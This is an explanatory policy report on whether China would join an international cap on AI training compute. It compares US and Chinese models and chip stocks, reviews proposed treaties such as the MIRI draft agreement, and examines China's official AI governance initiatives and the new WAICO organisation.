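# Would China join a global limit on AI computing power? The assumptions behind the plans

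## What is a global compute regime, and why would it need China?

A global compute regime is a set of international rules that limit, register or monitor the chips and calculations behind artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. No such regime exists, but several groups have proposed one, mostly to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to build it safely. The bluntest rule in such a regime is a compute cap, which forbids training runs or holdings of chips above a stated size.

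### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by having it process enormous quantities of text and other data while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips and many weeks. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. Each answer takes far less calculation than training, but the total adds up when there are many users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training, and inference for around a billion users. The same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector cannot tell from a chip count whether they are training a new model or running an old one.

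A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Press reports often confuse the two. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) to train.

AI chips are processors specialised for doing this arithmetic in parallel. Because they differ in speed, analysts usually compare them with the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. They convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion normally relies on the manufacturer's stated speed, but the real performance of some chips, including those made by China's Huawei, may be lower.

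### Why regulators look at chips

AI chips are easier to control than training methods because they are physical objects, while a method is information that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, a current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and the largest projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Governments already regulate AI through chips and computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute.

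Only a few firms, in a few countries, can make the chips. American firms design most of them. Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex machines in the process, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that TSMC packages with the processor, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with the American firm Micron as the third supplier. The finished chips go into data centres, most of which are in the United States. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. It supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

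### How many chip-days a training run takes

Discussions of caps regularly involve converting FLOP into chip-days. An H100 has a top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Its average speed is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable working figure, one H100 does 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 10^24 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19), or about 29,000 chip-days.

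*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

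| Size of run | Chip-days | On 16 H100s | On 1,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban begins) | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 116,000 | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |

The table assumes that the work divides perfectly among the chips, so the right-hand column understates the time needed. It also assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a developer who trains in an 8-bit format could need about half the time.

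Somebody with 16 hidden H100s would therefore need about five years to reach the forbidden size. With 1,000, it would take a month. Those 1,000 chips would cost about $34 million at the release price, draw about one megawatt and need only a small facility. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so hiding one chip in 16,000 would be enough. The argument that chips are big, costly and hard to hide is strong for the giant clusters at the frontier but much weaker at the threshold that the MIRI draft proposes.

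The thresholds also become outdated as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, what takes 29,000 chip-days now would take under 10,000 in a year and about 1,100 in three years. This is why their draft restricts some AI research as well as chips. They also acknowledge early signs that capability is starting to depend less on the size of the training run, as models gain from more computation during inference.

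### Why a limit needs China

A cap holds back only the developers it covers. If superintelligence would endanger everybody no matter who built it, as the MIRI group believes, a country that stops alone only delays the danger until another country catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China made a deal that nobody enforced elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer would overtake both countries in perhaps a couple of years. The plans therefore prioritize bringing in China, then the rest of the world.

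One can reject the premise about superintelligence and still accept that a cap would need China. Someone who wants a cap for another reason, such as slowing the spread of AI tools for cyberattack, faces the same difficulty as long as a Chinese lab can supply what American labs have agreed not to build. The argument depends, however, on how far behind China is. If it were five years behind, a unilateral pause might be worthwhile even without China.

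### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements made in 2026 are close to the MIRI figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The US government's test centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. It estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of test tasks together, as one could for students and exam questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine sets of tasks in five fields and found the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results put the gap at about two months, but DeepSeek chose those tests, whereas CAISI had committed itself to its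 list beforehand and included two sets of tasks that were not public. DeepSeek itself concedes a lag of roughly three to six months in its technical paper, as Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out. CAISI later rated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as similar to an American model from six months earlier, December 2025.

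CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, so its estimate warrants some caution, but Epoch AI's average is fairly close to it.

Evidence that China has caught up gets more attention. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the leading American ones in a test of front-end coding, and Axios covered the news in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American test centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model behind in at least one field, cyber attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it never gained full control over what the target runs,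 the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20.

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in benchmark scores at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure compares the scores of DeepSeek's latest model (81.1) and Anthropic's best (83.4) on a single benchmark, LiveBench. A percentage like this is hard to convert into time because scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum, where three points can represent weeks of progress or most of a year.

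The estimates also disagree on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Both of the institute's examples are Chinese models. In the most recent account, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that a gap of three to six months might grow to nine. Most of the dated comparisons fall between four and eight months, as does the 2025 estimate of six.

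### How much compute does each side have?

The imbalance in chips is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the best current estimate, based on customs records and production data. It estimates that, as of 27 October 2026, 72% of the AI compute that had entered use since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1.

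China's share of the world's computing power is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead of by location. It gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 and the five largest American data-centre operators over 70%, a ratio of about 14 to 1. But that count omits smuggled chips. The 5% is about one million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold worldwide, and Epoch AI believes that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million more by then. Including those raises the Chinese share to roughly 6.5% to 13% and lowers the ratio to between 11 to 1 and 5 to 1. None of these figures include compute that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, which is mostly legal under current US rules. Chinese facilities are also poorly documented, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own numbers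 for China, which run to July 2025, as lower bounds.

The ratio will also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Recent deliveries therefore make up much of the total, and a change in export rules would affect it quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports projections for 2026 in which the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China if smuggling stops, 10 times as much if smuggling continues, and about twice as much if Washington allows large chip sales to China.

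A lag of about half a year is shorter than a sevenfold advantage in compute would suggest. A tenfold advantage should give a lead of one to two years, according to the same essay. Part of the explanation is that no single model gets a whole country's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and much of that was used to serve customers. The other part is that Chinese labs learn methods from American ones through publications, theft and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

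This matters for the six months in the MIRI argument. During an American pause, a Chinese lab could keep copying until it caught up, and the measured lag is a fair guide to how long that would take. After that, the lab would have no one ahead to copy and would have to advance on its own ideas, with a much smaller stock of chips. Nobody knows how long it would then take to reach anything like superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues do not claim to know.

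## How do the published plans expect China to join?

In most of the published plans, China joins because its leaders come to fear superintelligence as much as the drafters do. In the others, it joins because it has fallen so far behind that a deal is its best remaining option. These routes need nearly opposite conditions, because shared fear works best between governments that see themselves as equally exposed, while the second route needs one side to be clearly winning.

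### Who would decide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives China no special role. It proposes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI later chose too, and would require developers who exceed 10^21 FLOP to show that they follow safety rules. Any state could join, and the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries with no AI labs could have brought it into force. Members would commit to working in good faith on sharing the benefits of safe AI, and could leave with six months' notice. The treaty sets no penalty for staying out. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States each have a veto.

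Miotti offered the draft as a template, which excuses some of its gaps. But it is stricter than its successors in one respect, because members would have to ban possessing and using models above the ceiling, as well as developing them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, including DeepSeek's. Developers have released many of these models for anyone to download, and no government could now collect all the copies.

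In the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, countries set up national institutions and pass laws that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase adds international institutions to stop geopolitical rivalry from undoing these measures. China would therefore start like every other country, by setting up a national regulator and licensing large models. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty that would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause dangerous development, but says the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective.

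The two drafts of 2025 are more concrete about who would hold power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published one of them, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It borrows from the UN, with a new agency overseen by a council of 15. The permanent members of the Security Council would hold five seats, and states elected by region would hold the other ten. Each member would have one vote, and a majority would settle most matters, including whether to send inspectors to a suspected site. China would have a permanent seat but no veto, so a majority could order a search of a Chinese data centre over Beijing's objection, or of an American one over Washington's.

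The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 keeps the thresholds from the book's draft but replaces its council with a new Executive Council. This council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues argue that the rules should reflect who holds power in AI, and that a small council can change them faster. The new design also removes an obvious Chinese objection to the earlier one, that a majority of other states could outvote Beijing on inspections in China.

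### What the MIRI agreement offers China

The main offer to China is parity with the United States. Either government could veto a decision of the technical body that runs the regime. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, so a Chinese inspector could stop a medium-sized run in California. Since China has far less AI compute than the United States, an equal say would be a considerable gain for Beijing. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

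China could also buy chips more freely. Sales between members would be approved by default, with the technical body tracking every chip, whereas Washington has restricted sales to China since 2022. Selling the machines that make chips would require the consent of both council members, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for the machines because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a state that built up a chip industry as a member and then left could go on producing chips for much longer. In practice, Washington could keep blocking the equipment that Chinese chipmakers most want.

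The restrictions on research support the same conclusion. They cover advances in chip manufacturing and the design of more efficient chips, because better chips would make secret data centres smaller and easier to hide. TSMC would have to stop advancing its manufacturing technology. The draft leaves open whether the technical body would count catching up with TSMC as an advance. If it did, Chinese chipmakers would have to stay behind TSMC.

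Both countries could continue to run their existing models on monitored chips, and companies could keep ownership of those chips. The agreement would mainly restrict training. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling of 10^24, so DeepSeek could no longer do training runs as large as one it has already completed. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each.

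Taiwan, where TSMC has its factories, cannot simply sign as another state, because China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that an arrangement for the chip factories could copy the one for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. However, the chip factories matter far more to China and the United States than Taiwan's reactors did.

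A member would have to give up a lot to leave. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a common condition in arms control treaties. But during those 12 months it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to do this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the NPT, built nuclear weapons and carried on despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

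### Where the fear would come from

None of these terms would persuade a government that sees superintelligence mainly as a prize. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would become willing to act, and that a draft agreement should be ready when they do. The plan also allows for smaller steps first, starting with joint declarations and information exchanges.

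MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) likens the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. The plan therefore doesn't require much trust. Britain and the Soviet Union had little when they became allies in July 1941, three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. But the German threat was already visible, while Scher and colleagues insist that governments must stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Governments would have to be convinced of the danger by arguments, expert warnings or accidents with weaker systems.

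Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also reduce risks other than extinction, including mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability. Beijing could therefore support one for those reasons. However, a government worried mainly about unemployment or misuse might prefer domestic regulation, which costs less and does not require admitting American inspectors.

### What happens to a state that refuses

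Most of the pressure in the MIRI plan is on countries other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by those two could attract nearly everyone else. In a post about countries that stay out, MIRI proposes offering those that join use of the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications, technical assistance, and help with the cost of monitoring, which is hardest for small economies to bear. Members would not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition, and would ban imports of their AI services. A country outside that already had many chips could also face trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. MIRI argues that most such countries depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

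That argument assumes that China has joined the coalition. The same post claims that a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for any outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The claim doesn't cover a coalition without China, which would then be the most important outsider and which designs and makes its own AI chips. China could also sell chips to other holdouts and buy their AI services. The book's draft would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A sales ban could achieve this for a country with no chips, but China already has a large stock, which someone would have to take away or destroy.

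According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, as a last resort. Members need not take part, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against such projects outside the agreement. By signing, China would therefore commit to standing aside if the United States sabotaged a data centre in a third country, perhaps one friendly to China. Chinese leaders might find this as hard to accept as inspections at home.

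China could also sign and then cheat. Because the council of two acts only by consensus, it could not order a special inspection of a Chinese site, or find China in violation, unless China agreed. The United States would have the same veto. Each power would be left with its own intelligence service and its right under the agreement to take protective action without the council's prior approval. This design makes the regime easier for Beijing to join but harder to enforce against Beijing, and the majority voting in the book's draft does the opposite. Other arms control treaties between great powers have involved the same trade-off.

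### Does a treaty suit the way China is governed?

*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay written for a policy exercise of the research group Apart Research, tests ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, against the incentives of Chinese officials and firms. The plan calls for national regulators with enough independence to shut down training runs and even dissolve companies. The essay argues that no Chinese regulator has such independence. Its best-known example is the financial technology company Ant Group. In 2020, after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulation, regulators blocked its stock-market listing at the last minute under pressure from central authorities.

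The example confirms that Chinese regulators follow the leadership, but it also shows that the leadership can stop one of the country's most powerful firms almost overnight. If Beijing wanted a compute cap, its regulators could probably impose one. If Beijing did not want one, an independent regulator would be of little use, and Washington would not rely on it anyway. Under the MIRI agreement, each member needs only "a domestic agency" to oversee research, and foreign inspectors would work in the data centres. The criticism therefore counts against *A Narrow Path* but largely does not apply to the later MIRI agreement.

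The essay itself proposes something close to this. It would replace independence with competence, transparency and outside supervision, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies inside party-led ministries. The essay does not discuss how inspections under a compute cap would differ. As one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, China accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily, at facilities it has put forward itself, but inspectors enforcing a compute cap would need to look for undeclared facilities.

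Local government is a harder problem. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. The essay expects officials who see an AI lab or data centre as a source of growth and prestige to do the same. In the clean-air campaign, a determined central government again got its way, but it took years and required sending its own inspection teams. A fairly small hidden cluster could reach the ceiling in about a month, so an agreement that relied on Beijing to discover local cheating might well learn of it too late.

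The essay's example of cheating by firms is a lab that trains several models below the threshold and merges them into a much stronger one. An inspector who saw all the training runs could add up their operations and compare the total with the cap, so the trick works only if the inspector relies on the company's paperwork. The essay warns that this would happen because internal oversight in Chinese companies is weak, and it cites Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data. Companies elsewhere cheat too (Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised emissions tests), so this seems to be an argument for outside inspection everywhere.

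The essay's last and most serious point is that China might sign while it needs foreign chips and leave once it can make enough of its own. North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could build a bomb, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a priority, and Russia withdrew from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. These cases suggest that the risk has little to do with China's political system, since great powers leave treaties that no longer suit them. The essay also grants that the United States and its AI companies may currently be the larger obstacle to a deal.

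The point about chips creates a timing problem for the plans that rely on fear. If the essay is right, foreign leverage over China is strongest now and will shrink as Chinese factories improve. But Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist now, and they hope it will grow as leaders learn more about the danger. A deal needs political will to grow before foreign leverage shrinks too much.

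### A deal from a position of strength

Other writers would race first and negotiate later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence first and keep its secrets from China. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for rules against the spread of the technology. He expected China to accept because it would have no better option.

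Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a clear lead, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips, and to offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. He expected that as more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually prefer the same deal to competing with a stronger opponent. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slower pace. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* lists three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the third depends on other governments, including China's.

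A deal from strength has the advantage that Chinese leaders need not believe AI could cause extinction, only that they have lost the race. But if China will negotiate only once the United States has built superintelligence or is on the verge of it, the deal would come too late to prevent the development that the MIRI plan is meant to stop. Scher and colleagues reject racing ahead for this reason, since they think nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

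Chinese leaders might also never see the lead as decisive. With Chinese models only months behind, they could reasonably hope to catch up, and every restriction on chips gives them another reason to build their own. If the lead did become decisive, China's government would have a strong motive to sabotage its rival before losing for good. Aschenbrenner gave this danger as a reason to make the offer.

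| Plan | Route to Chinese participation | Offer to China | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ratifies like any other state | Good-faith work on sharing the benefits of safe AI | No penalty |
| *A Narrow Path* | Passes its own laws, then joins international institutions | Protection from a common danger; joint safety research | A matter for the second phase |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | Signs out of shared fear | A permanent council seat without a veto; supervised use of chips | No right to AI chips; protective action |
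| Scher and colleagues | Founds the regime with the United States out of shared fear | A veto, inspectors at American sites, easier chip purchases | Loss of chip supplies, sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Gives in once the American lead is decisive | Non-interference and a share of the benefits | Faces a superior United States alone |
| Amodei, 2024 | Gives in once a coalition of democracies has isolated it | The benefits that coalition partners get | Fewer chips and a stronger opponent |

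### Six assumptions

The plans differ considerably, but together they depend on six assumptions. The MIRI agreement requires nearly all of them. A deal from strength does not require the first, but it depends more on the fourth and fifth.

1. Shared fear: Chinese and American leaders will come to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves, and will do so before anyone builds it.
2. Acceptable terms: China will find a limit compatible with its ambitions, even if it signs while behind in chips and models.
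3. Workable checks: each side can detect serious cheating by the other, using inspections that both will tolerate.
4. Lasting leverage: China will need foreign chips and equipment for long enough that access to them can bring it in and keep it in.
5. Credible threats: a government that refuses, cheats or leaves will believe that others would sabotage or attack its data centres, and will give way instead of retaliating.
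6. Third states that follow: the Gulf states, India, Russia and others will accept the limits once the two largest powers do, and will not offer a home to the work that those powers have forbidden.

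## What has China officially proposed on AI governance?

China has made proposals on AI governance every year since 2023, but none of the main ones addressed to other countries mentions a limit on training compute. They discuss computing power as something to build, standardise and share. A domestic technical framework from 2024 comes closest to setting a threshold, but it recommends registering powerful systems, not limiting their size. Any prediction of how Beijing would respond to a proposed cap therefore has to rest on the general principles in these texts, some of which would support a cap and some of which would give China grounds to refuse one.

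### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the first proposal, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), asks all countries to test AI according to its level of risk, share AI knowledge and give developing countries more say. It asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to keep them under human control. It also supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

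The Initiative has no signatories and creates no legal obligation for anyone, including China. Five days after the announcement, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General for his reference (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which asks the international community to widen developing countries' access to AI. Xi has said that it passed by consensus, meaning without a vote, while Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports 140 countries in favour. Both can be true if the 140 were co-sponsors. The resolution is a recommendation and is not legally binding.

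A Russian resolution stressing the need to keep a handful of companies and states from monopolising AI met more opposition in a General Assembly committee in November 2026. Vedomosti reports that 79 countries voted for it and 57 against, with 42 abstaining. China's texts contain similar language about monopolies. The UN can evidently adopt an offer to help poorer countries catch up without a vote, but an attack on monopolies divides it, and so would any cap that China justified in those terms.

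At home, a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework classifies the risks of AI and recommends countermeasures, mainly to developers, service providers and users. The first version recommends registering AI systems whose computing power and reasoning ability pass a threshold, and requiring them to have safety protections from design to retirement. It does not specify the threshold or forbid anything, so the recommendation is closer to the duties that several other governments already attach to large training runs than to a cap. The second version added preventing loss of control to the framework's guiding principles. Both versions are non-binding guidance.

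The 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai produced a longer list of requests to governments, companies and researchers everywhere. *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points. The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, tiered management and shared information about threats. The fourth calls for faster construction of data centres and computing power around the world, with help for the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The eleventh makes the UN "the main channel" and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These bodies only study and discuss AI, whereas in 2023 China had been willing to discuss an institution "to govern AI". The plan has no signatories and no legal force.

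### Xi's 2026 speech and the new organisation

In his speech opening the 2026 conference, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control" (*Full text*, Xi, 2026). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. None of the measures he listed is a halt or a ceiling. He paired them with an apparent objection to American export controls, calling on countries in the same paragraph to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

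Xi also said that over five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, provide several regional groups with centres for AI applications, and let 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. He pledged no chips, which China itself is short of. However, improved access to computing power is one of the eight areas in a plan that Chinese government departments issued the same day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

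The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China first proposed in July 2025, is the only one of these projects based on a treaty. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The number has since grown to 38. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29.

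The agreement will bind the states that ratify it, but its obligations are fairly mild. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's objectives as wider cooperation, easier access to AI technologies and services, and the promotion of safe and ethical AI. None of these involves inspecting data centres or restricting training. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman as saying the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

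It was not entirely clear in late November 2026 whether the agreement establishing WAICO had taken effect. China was the first to ratify it, on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and Russia accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so it may have confused the two. By then the members had held their first summit, in Beijing, where an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power for all countries and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

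Analysts disagree about what WAICO is for. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes two views. The first is that China wants to set standards and make developing countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that WAICO could merge with a fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General, because its programme of training and access closely matches the fund. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the conference, thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. Either way, WAICO could not enforce a global cap in its present form, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which is not a member.

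### Clauses that a cap could build on

The Initiative asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as the MIRI group believes, the only way to comply is not to build one. No official Chinese text draws that conclusion. The Initiative lists this demand with others for more accurate data and more predictable systems, which suggests that its drafters expected careful engineering to be enough. Arcesati notes in DigiChina that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A cap would do little to advance any of these.

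Tiered management is a better fit for the MIRI agreement, which effectively has three tiers, since it leaves small training runs alone, monitors medium-sized ones and bans large ones. But China's international texts sort AI by risk, and training compute is only a rough guide to risk. A small model that helps design pathogens could belong in a higher tier than a much larger translation model. The texts also describe the tiers as levels of management and do not mention one in which development is forbidden.

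Some of the technical requests could be useful to inspectors. The Initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The Action Plan calls for a unified standard for computing power and for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. A cap would need an agreed unit of computing power, although the plan's standard seems intended to let different countries' infrastructure work together. Graylin and colleagues also report that several people in Shanghai brought up, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That standard would cover the testing of finished models, which is less intrusive than counting chips or checking the size of a training run.

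The third point in favour is the role of the UN. China wants rules that the whole world has agreed on, and in 2026 Xi asked for a consensus-based framework "at an early date". A compute cap agreed at the UN would fit, but it could take a very long time, because the Initiative calls for wide participation, decisions by consensus and "a gradual approach". The published plans, by contrast, call for a limit to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues chose a council of two partly because a small body can act quickly.

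### Clauses that stand in the way

According to the Initiative, all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or political system. Under a single global ceiling, a country that has never trained a model near 10^24 FLOP would lose the right to try, after American and Chinese companies had already passed that size. One could argue that the ceiling still respects equal rights because it applies to everybody, and the Initiative also asks for "equal rules". But China presents itself as the advocate of countries that have not trained such models, and Xi warned in his speech against "creating new historical injustice in AI". China would have to explain to its WAICO partners why they should give up the chance to catch up. It would have a similar complaint itself, since it would accept the limit while behind the United States.

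The Initiative also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. This is fairly obviously aimed at the United States, which had begun restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier. The word "unilateral" leaves China some room to accept a global limit, because restrictions that it had agreed to would not be unilateral. The clause is harder to reconcile with enforcement, because members of the MIRI agreement would stop selling AI chips to countries that stay out. As a founder, China would have to impose the kind of export restrictions it has criticised the United States for.

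China might manage this inconsistency. According to press reports cited by Graylin and colleagues, in July 2026 China was considering tighter export controls on its own advanced models and chip technology. If it adopts them, it will itself be restricting access to AI.

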